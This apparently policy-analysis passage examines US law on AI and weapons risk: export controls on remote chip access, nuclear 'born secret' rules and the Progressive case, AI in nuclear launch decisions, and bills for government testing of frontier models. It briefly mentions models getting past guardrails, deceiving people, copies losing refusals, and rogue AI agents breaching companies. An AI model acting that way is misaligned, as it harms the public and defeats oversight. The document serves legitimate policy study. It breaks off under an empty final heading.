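The November 2026 rule targets that practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. In the preamble to the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026),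 the Bureau of Industry and Security says that advanced AI could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction".

Suppose a data centre in Japan wants American chips to train a biological model for a Chinese company. Under the 2025 guidance, the supplier needed a licence if it knew that the model would help make weapons. Now it needs one whenever the Chinese company's share of the computing power exceeds the threshold, whatever the model is for. That share is much easier to check than a customer's intentions. But many biological design tools need far fewer than 760 chips to train, so a weapons programme could stay below the threshold, and the government would again have to show what the supplier knew.

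The rule could also affect access to finished models. Holland & Knight notes that it covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but provides models to a Chinese company. This seems to be the first time Commerce has used chip controls to influence who may use a model as well as who may train one. However, the control applies only to chips that have left the United States, so a data centre in Virginia could apparently offer the same service without a licence if it knew of no weapons purpose.

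The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale questions whether Commerce has the authority for all of it, because the bureau previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access that Congress has not passed. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress could settle part of the question through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want that bill to include language from the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875). The latest version of that act would bar China for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

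### The user at home

Export law does little to stop an American in the United States from getting help from an American model, because nothing crosses a border and telling a citizen something is not a deemed export. A chatbot could have given detailed instructions to William Christopher Gibbs, whose ricin case in Georgia failed because of an outdated reference, without an export taking place. In principle, the law is stricter about sharing information with a German postdoctoral researcher in the United States, because that can be a deemed export.

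The ban on knowing support does little to fill this gap. It covers biological weapons "in or by any country", which read literally could include the United States, but Commerce administers it as part of a system for controlling foreign trade. A company that knowingly helped a domestic attacker would also already risk prosecution for aiding the crime. The ban doesn't cover the harder case of a company that helps an attacker unknowingly.

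### The case for and against controlling models

The weights of a closed model are the natural thing to control against a foreign state programme, because a government that obtained a copy could remove the safeguards and run the model in secret. Commerce could restore a control on weights by regulation, without waiting for Congress. It can act faster in a single case, because the rules on US persons let it tell a company directly that a particular activity needs a licence. If officials learned that a foreign weapons laboratory was using an American model, they could order the company by phone to stop the service, then put the order in writing within two working days.

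An export control on model weights would be difficult to enforce, because weights are files that can be stolen and sent abroad without a licence. It would mainly affect companies that intend to comply, although it might push them to protect their models better. It would not restrict capable models that foreign developers publish. If officials treated a model's answers or code as controlled technology, deemed-export rules could make it harder for American laboratories to employ foreign researchers, many of whom work on safeguards.

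Controlling open-weight models would be harder still, because Commerce would have to narrow the exclusion for published information. That exclusion already has exceptions that keep some published encryption software under control, along with certain files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun. A comparable exception for biology might cover files that are ready for a DNA synthesizer and encode a listed toxin or virus. This would be much narrower than a control on models, and the gun rule shows that officials can define such a file by what a machine can do with it. But the genomes of many dangerous viruses have been public for years, so the exception would be useful mainly for new designs.

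It would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export limits on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The court left room for the government to restrict it, and no one knows whether judges would treat model weights, which people can't read, the same way. Commerce would have a stronger case for restricting a file used to make a toxin than for requiring a licence to publish a general-purpose model.

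## Nuclear secrecy and nuclear export law

Export law mostly exempts published science. The law restricts nuclear weapons information much more strictly, because the government can claim it as secret even if a private citizen worked it out from library materials.

### Classified from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until officials remove it, and the U.S. Code lets them put some weapon-design information back.

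The Atomic Energy Act automatically classifies new information about nuclear weapon design, even if a physicist with no government connection discovers it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", though the phrase doesn't appear in the Act. Other national security information stays unclassified until an official decides to classify it, and officials can do that only with information the government owns, produces or controls.

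The definition, read literally, covers a lot of textbook physics. But the Energy Department has declassified most of the information needed for civilian reactors, so disputes are usually about weapon design and the production of nuclear material.

The offences involving Restricted Data, all in title 42 of the U.S. Code, depend on what a person does with the data and why, so knowing it is not in itself a crime.

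| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life |
| 2274(b) | Communicating it to anyone | Having reason to believe that someone will use it in either of those ways | 10 years |
| 2275 | Acquiring it | Intending either result | Life |
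| 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying certain documents that contain it | Intending either result | Life |
| 2277 | Passing it to an unauthorised person, as a current or former federal employee, contractor or licensee | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | None (fine only) |

Section 2274(b) matters most for AI because it requires only "reason to believe" that the information will be used to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign country, even a friendly one. By contrast, the ban on teaching someone to make a weapon requires either intent or knowledge of a particular recipient's plans. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

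### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had relied on public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction on 26 March (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

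The government argued that it could censor even public facts if someone combined them into something dangerous enough. Warren saw concepts in the article that he couldn't find in the public literature. He also gave weight to the skill needed to recognise the relevant facts and ask the right questions. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a language model seemed to help novices with much the same tasks.

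Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and a team of scientists. He was effectively asking about uplift for a state, and he considered time saved to be enough.

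American courts strongly disfavour prior restraints, which are orders that stop someone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated that case as different because it concerned history rather than weapon design and involved no specific statute. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that the government could block publication of troop movements in wartime, and Warren compared the technical parts of Morland's article to those movements.

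Warren also relied on what he called a disparity of risk. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling for it could lead to nuclear war. This argument is weak on its own because it leaves out how likely the war is, so a judge could use it to suppress almost any article about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

### How the case ended

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that "the secret is out", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Much evidence supported this. According to EBSCO, an American Civil Liberties Union investigator found technical reports on hydrogen bombs publicly available at the Los Alamos laboratory, and the government then reclassified the reports and closed the library. Physicists at another national laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing public sources for the supposed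 secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Warren's opinion on the magazine's request was classified, so the defendants never got to read it.

The government dropped its case after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc.*). The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days (*The H-Bomb Case*).

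No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government could suppress information that a private person had worked out, though Warren expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, and he made it within weeks, without a trial, based on written statements from experts on both sides. The government can still cite his opinion as support, but a publisher can reply that the only real attempt to use the power against the press failed.

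The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle. It warned in its brief that the same conflict could arise over another technology, such as recombinant DNA, which might one day produce means of destruction whose details should not be published.

### A model that repeats a leak

Suppose someone steals a weapons document and posts it online, a developer's software collects it as training data, and the model repeats part of it to a user. The developer has probably communicated Restricted Data, because the leak doesn't declassify the document and section 2274 covers people who hold Restricted Data "lawfully or unlawfully".

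Whether that is a crime depends on what the developer had reason to believe. A company has a good defence if it did not know the document was in its data. Ignoring a government warning would leave it with a poor defence, especially if it has users worldwide and so can hardly deny that a foreign nation might benefit.

Section 2277 is a less obvious risk. It doesn't require any expectation of harm, and read literally it covers any company with a federal contract, including most leading AI developers. But the company must still communicate the data knowingly and have reason to believe it is restricted. The company may struggle to find out whether it is, because officials generally refuse to confirm whether published information is classified. Confirming it would reveal that a leak is genuine.

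### A model that works it out

A model could also reach a classified conclusion from unclassified papers, as Morland did. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sees "a high chance" of liability under the Act if that happens. It notes that Warren seemed to infer the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article. A prosecutor could also quote developers' public warnings that their models might soon pose nuclear risks.

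I think that overstates the danger of a prosecution. Warren was deciding whether to stop an article, not whether anyone was guilty, and the magazine's editors knew exactly what they planned to print and that the government considered it restricted. An AI company may never see the answer in question. Its general warnings show that it knew such answers were possible, but not that it had reason to believe this one would help a foreign country.

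An injunction seems more plausible than a conviction, though it would be awkward to write because the court would have to order the company to block certain answers without revealing them. The company would probably end up building a filter with government help, much like the nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA developed voluntarily.

The Princeton researchers suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. With a closed model that its developer can filter, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. If a court accepted that distinction, posting the weights could count as disclosing Restricted Data to the whole world. Officials would first have to show that the weights contained the information, and no court appears to have considered what that means for a file of billions of numbers.

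### A tester without a clearance

Suppose a university team without security clearances asks a model questions about nuclear weapons to test whether it is dangerous. The researchers can't check the answers, but if one is correct, they have Restricted Data on their laptops. They aren't guilty of acquiring it, because they didn't intend to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The government could still try to stop them from publishing it.

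This distorts what the public learns, because a team that finds no problem can say so freely, while one that finds a serious problem may have to withhold the evidence. A permit wouldn't solve this. The Energy Department can grant private parties access to Restricted Data, but federal regulations (eCFR) limit those permits to data on civil uses of atomic energy.

The largest developers can have the National Nuclear Security Administration test their models in a classified setting, but smaller ones have no obvious way to arrange this. The Princeton researchers want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for all developers. They note that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

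### Free speech and state law

Lawyers don't agree on how much of this the First Amendment allows. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it probably protects generated text as the product of a tool, not necessarily as the speech of an entity. They consider the Atomic Energy Act a precedent for classifying AI research, but think such classification would be a classic prior restraint. They treat limits on open release or on access through a developer's servers as a related type, the administrative prior restraint. Courts sometimes accept these if officials must decide quickly and the applicant can go to a judge.

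A narrow order would be the most likely to succeed. Judge Warren restrained only the technical parts of one article, under a statute about one kind of weapon. A court would be going much further if it stopped a developer from releasing a general-purpose model that might reveal a nuclear secret among millions of harmless answers.

The Act could also displace state law. The Princeton researchers argue that it might have preempted part of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons, because the Act has no clause preserving state powers over nuclear information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court tested the point. The argument is stronger against a state rule on what models may reveal than against a lawsuit after a disaster. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control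 of nuclear safety didn't bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination.

The Princeton researchers question whether restricting information would be the right tool if ordinary people could use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case, they would put more effort into controls further downstream, and nuclear law already has several.

### Advice, equipment and fuel

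An American engineer who advises a foreign enrichment plant needs the Energy Department's approval even if he ships no goods and uses no secret information. The Atomic Energy Act bans Americans from helping to produce special nuclear material abroad, directly or indirectly, unless the government authorises it. The NNSA administers the department's rules, which are in part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 810).

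Part 810 authorises some help with civilian reactors in advance for approved countries. Other help needs specific authorisation, as does any help with enrichment or with separating plutonium from spent fuel, whatever the destination. The Secretary of Energy must find that the activity won't be "inimical to the interest of the United States", and the State Department must agree. Sharing nuclear technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also require approval, as with Commerce's deemed exports. A wilful violation carries up to 10 years in prison, or life if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

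Like the general export rules, part 810 excludes public information, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that explains a published reactor textbook. But if a company trained an AI system on a reactor manufacturer's confidential designs and sold access to a foreign utility, the system's answers might transfer controlled technology, and the company would need to check whether the customer's country was on the approved list.

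The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of physical goods under 10 CFR 110, including reactors, enrichment plants, parts specially designed for them, and nuclear material. Before a reactor or its fuel can be exported, the recipient generally needs a cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires it. The recipient promises peaceful use, accepts international inspection, and agrees to get US permission before reprocessing the fuel or passing it to anyone else. American control therefore continues after the shipment arrives, which is rarely possible with bacteria.

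The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates these rules between countries. It was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its nearly 50 members include China and Russia, neither of which belongs to the Australia Group on biological and chemical goods. Members agree to supply items on a "trigger list" only under international safeguards, and a second list covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. As in the Australia Group, no treaty binds the members and each government issues its own licences. The rules therefore depend a good deal on how members choose to interpret them. China, for example, has supplied reactors to Pakistan over other members' objections.

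### Control of material as a backstop

These controls have failed before. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to several countries, using parts from workshops around the world. Libya bought centrifuge parts and received weapon design documents from the network. It gave up its programme in December 2003, after the United States and its partners intercepted a shipload of parts. By then it had not produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

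Libya had far better design information than we can safely assume a chatbot would provide, and it still had no weapon. Publishing Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb plainly didn't give everyone the ability to build one either. Five countries had a hydrogen bomb when he wrote it. Since then, only two more, India and North Korea, have claimed to have tested one, and experts dispute India's claim, though nobody can rule out that the article helped.

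Nuclear law can still work if secrecy fails, because fissile material would still be hard to obtain. Inspectors can also weigh the material and check for losses.

Biological law can rely much less on controlling materials. An inspector can't detect the theft of a pathogen by weighing the stock, because a thief needs only a trace to grow more. Screening DNA orders is the nearest equivalent to controlling fissile material, but it has a gap for private buyers.

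The nuclear backstop's one serious weakness is that it doesn't help once someone has stolen finished material. The law then depends on guards, accounting and the criminal ban on possessing nuclear material without authority.

### AI in the decision to launch

AI could also contribute to a nuclear catastrophe if a country that already has nuclear weapons let software decide when to use them. American policy is to leave that decision to people. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted by ExecutiveGov, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

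Congress put part of this policy into the defence act for fiscal 2025. The act states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy sets no penalty and does not limit spending.

An earlier bill would have gone further. Its purpose was to bar federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The House version had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican cosponsors. Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version on 1 May 2023, and it was sent to the Armed Services Committee that day but advanced no further, according to ProPublica's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). Both versions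 lapsed in January 2025.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 revived the idea. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the committee reported on 15 June, has separate sections on autonomous weapons, prohibited uses of AI and human oversight of the use of force. None of their headings mentions nuclear weapons, so the launch ban appears to be part of a broader provision.

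The ban would leave out much of what leads up to a launch. According to Liang, it doesn't cover AI that selects nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. It also doesn't seem to cover AI used to warn a president that an attack is under way. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed exercise data into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. If a president had only minutes to decide and only an AI system's confident but mistaken warning to go on, the decision would formally be the president's but might still be wrong. The 2022 policy is broader on this point because it covers actions that inform the president's decision.

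The case for a statute is that the Pentagon can change its own rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). The House defence bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force. Neither Liang nor Basumallik and colleagues mention a launch ban in the House bill.

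The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. The last Senate action BillTrack50 lists is the withdrawal on 23 July of a motion to take up the committee's bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a combined version. Senator Tim Kaine expected this to happen alongside a deal on defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the final act omits the launch ban, or Congress runs out of time on 3 January, the 2025 statement of policy will remain in place. A future administration could depart from that statement without breaking any criminal law or spending limit.

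## Government testing of AI models

Officials mostly rely on the company that wants to sell an AI model to tell them whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Several bills would have federal experts test the most powerful models themselves. Today, such testing happens only when the developer agrees.

### Why the government would do the testing

Only the government can properly test AI models for nuclear weapons risks, because much of what a tester needs to know is Restricted Data. Secrecy matters less in biology, where most of the relevant science is public, and private groups such as SecureBio and Active Site already run trials. But intelligence agencies may know where foreign biological weapons programmes got stuck, which a company could only guess.

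Developers also have a financial stake in the result, so outside checks are useful for close calls such as Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold. Government testers don't profit from sales, but an agency that is waiting to use a model may not want to delay it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

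A government tester can also ask every company's models the same questions. Anthropic and OpenAI define their own danger levels, so a reader can't tell whether a model that reaches "CB-1" at one company would count as "High" at the other. A common test could show whether a new model gives more dangerous help than those already on sale, which matters because holding back a model that doesn't would achieve little.

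### A test from start to finish

Government testers checking whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon learn more if the company gives them a version without safeguards before release, as well as an ordinary customer account. With only the account, they would see just what the model says with its safeguards on. If the version without safeguards gives no useful help, the safeguards hardly matter, but if it gives a lot, the testers need to find out how easily a user could get round them.

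The company could also hand over the weights, so that the testers could run the model on secure government computers and ask classified questions without the company seeing them. The government would then have to protect the weights from foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service warns of a similar risk if federal systems collect sensitive details about many companies' models.

The testers might start with fixed sets of questions, which are quick and allow comparison with other models. Specialists would then question the model at length, pressing it on vague answers and checking whether it can correct a mistake. They would also have to judge how much of its help a competent person could have found without it. A month is too short for a laboratory trial, since Active Site's took eight weeks. The finding would therefore rest on the question sets and expert opinion, which predicted laboratory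 results poorly in 2025.

Finally, the testers report to the company. If they found that the model helped with steps that published sources explain badly, and that its safeguards were easy to get past, the company could retrain the model, strengthen the safeguards, offer it only to vetted customers or postpone the release. Under the present arrangement, it could also release the model on schedule without acting on the findings.

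### CAISI and the NNSA

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release. The evaluations focus on risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for making the test results public. No federal statute requires a developer to submit a model to CAISI or to act on the results.

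CAISI also has a small budget and no permanent director. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

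Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but altering or muting findings would remove much of the reason for having government testers.

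FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI has no formal authorization from Congress, which makes it easier for an administration to reshape or close it. The draft bill, published in June 2026 by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and CAISI's standards would remain voluntary.

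The NNSA runs the classified nuclear tests, also by agreement with developers. Its work with Anthropic led to the nuclear classifier, but another developer could decline to take part.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that he had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) calls the final text a minor win for the industry because it cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30.

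The order asks developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them. It prohibits using this framework to require licences, preclearance or permits (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

A model is "covered" based on its ability to hack, which the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies measure with a classified benchmark. A model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order doesn't require anyone to test models for biological or nuclear risks, and the Congressional Research Service's list of agencies with tasks under the order includes neither the Energy Department nor the health department. However, a model that is very good at hacking will often be good at biology too, and Davis Wright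 Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

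The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch an error. It recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The same arrangement could also work for testing AI models for nuclear risks.

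Industry worries more about what might follow the order, and BGR Group reports a general fear that the voluntary system will become compulsory. TechTarget (2026) questions how voluntary it will be for companies that sell to federal agencies, since refusing a large customer's request is awkward. Officials have already gone beyond voluntary requests at least once. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but doesn't name the legal power that officials used.

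### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026. Its official purpose is to have the NNSA set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program" (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026). The bill went to the House Science Committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026).

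*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the fullest account of the program. The national laboratories would test whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get past their own guardrails, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the government would have to protect their trade secrets. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year on its findings and on whether more legislation was needed, then update the report annually. The program would last seven years.

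The bill would have the laboratories look for "AI nuclear incidents". According to Deseret News, which draws on the bill's text, the term includes technical help that would probably be useful to someone illegally making, obtaining or using nuclear weapons or material. Covering ways of obtaining material is sensible, since a test of physics knowledge alone would miss advice on stealing it. Any output of Restricted Data would also count, even if it was too trivial to help anyone.

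Accounts differ on who would have to take part. Jacobs's office describes a duty only for developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a developer could also qualify by using an enormous amount of computing power for training. Only the second version could cover a start-up that trains one very large model on a smaller budget.

Neither account mentions a power to stop a model's release. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the testing is research and "not putting guardrails on it", and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Maloy wants to understand the risks without over-regulating.

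### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a broader program in September 2025. Their bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies one.

Those developers would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and supply whatever it needed on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, or publish its weights, without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

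The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and damage to labour markets. They also include the risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. The bill doesn't name biological or nuclear weapons, so the department could test for both but wouldn't have to. The definition also doesn't clearly cover a lone American attacker.

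The ban on deployment applies only to developers that do not take part in the testing, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done very badly in the tests. The text also does not clearly require testing to finish before release.

According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the daily fine would hurt even the largest companies. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, which is nearly the average annual spending of a company that only just met the ATOMIC Act's threshold. A company that spends tens of billions a year could treat that as a routine expense. But the bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much higher.

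S. 2938 would also require more long-term planning than the ATOMIC Act. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill's program, like the ATOMIC Act's, would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

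The idea may return in a larger package. A 2026 draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has sections with the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's sections on the duty to participate and the evaluation program.

### The 2024 precursor and two newer bills

An older bill is better suited to biological and nuclear threats. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment, specifically for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises the bill as prohibiting the deployment of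 risky models.

Romney's bill covered general-purpose models and models designed for biology, chemistry or nuclear work, but only if their training took more than 10^26 operations. Even the biology model Evo 2 took far fewer, so the mention of biology was mostly symbolic.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, revived compulsory review in the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline,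 so understaffing would weaken the bill.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would apply to companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. Its list of "covered incidents" includes a model showing capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons that the company hadn't previously disclosed to the department. Such a rule could alert officials to a worrying result without a government test. But it wouldn't cover developers without defence contracts, and it relies on the company to notice the problem.

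| Measure | Tester | Who is covered | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Developers that sign | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Developers that volunteer models with advanced hacking ability | The developer decides |
| ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | NNSA and national laboratories | Developers that have invested $2 billion in five years | Report to Congress |
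| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Developers of systems trained with over 10^26 operations | Reports to the developer and Congress |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Recommendations that generally hold up release |
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Commerce Department | Developers of certain models trained with over 10^26 operations | Ban on deploying risky models |

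The bills in the table that haven't already lapsed will do so on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Who falls below the threshold

A spending threshold is easy to check from company accounts and exempts universities and most start-ups. Deseret News expects the ATOMIC Act to cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. But spending is only a rough measure of danger. A retailer could spend $2 billion on AI for product recommendations, while a small company might cheaply modify a powerful open-weight model and remove its safeguards. S. 2938 would probably cover that small company, because its definition includes anyone who substantially modifies a system above the computing threshold.

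Caprio responded that testing the largest developers would effectively test smaller ones too, since many train their models on the answers of bigger models. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This is only partly convincing, because a copied model may inherit the original's knowledge without its refusals. A reassuring result from testing the original with its safeguards on would therefore be weak evidence that the copy is safe. Smaller developers also use training data of their own.

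Fixed thresholds also become outdated. If training gets cheaper, a developer will be able to build a model as capable as today's best for much less than $2 billion or with far fewer than 10^26 operations. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

### What a report can prevent

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results, sets national standards and can order recalls. Buyers couldn't read a classified report on an AI model, and neither the ATOMIC Act nor S. 2938 would let the testers keep the model off the market based on the report's findings.

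A report could still have some legal effect, at least for nuclear weapons. If the NNSA told a company that its model revealed Restricted Data useful to a foreign country, the company would struggle to argue later that it had no "reason to believe" this, the test in section 2274(b) of title 42 of the U.S. Code. A sensible lawyer would advise fixing the model before release. A similar warning about biology would have less legal effect, because the ban on teaching someone to make a weapon is harder to break unknowingly.

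Supporters also see the reports as groundwork for later laws. "We can't let crisis make our decisions," Caprio told Deseret News. Lawmakers now have evidence only from the developers and a few private groups, and a compulsory program would give them another source. But Congress could receive worrying reports for seven years and still do nothing.

Secrecy makes that more likely, since voters can't press for action on findings they never see. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The Energy Department could publish only the overall result, as with the NNSA's current tests. Publication would also give companies a reason to fix problems before their customers heard about them.

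### The missing biological program

No pending bill appears to create a program like the ATOMIC Act's solely for biological weapons. The closest existing effort is CAISI's voluntary work, and the closest proposal is the American AI Security Act. The case for a dedicated program seems stronger for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because the evidence of AI uplift is much stronger in biology and nuclear law has a further safeguard in the control of fissile material.

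The best argument for starting with nuclear weapons is that private testers can't test models for nuclear risks, whereas they already test for biological ones. But private testers rely on developers to provide models without safeguards, and they have limited budgets. Detecting a doubling of novices' success rate in the laboratory would take a trial of at least 500 people. A federal program with compulsory access to models could run such a trial, but the trial would take far longer than a 30-day review, so its results could only inform decisions about later models.

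### Staff and money

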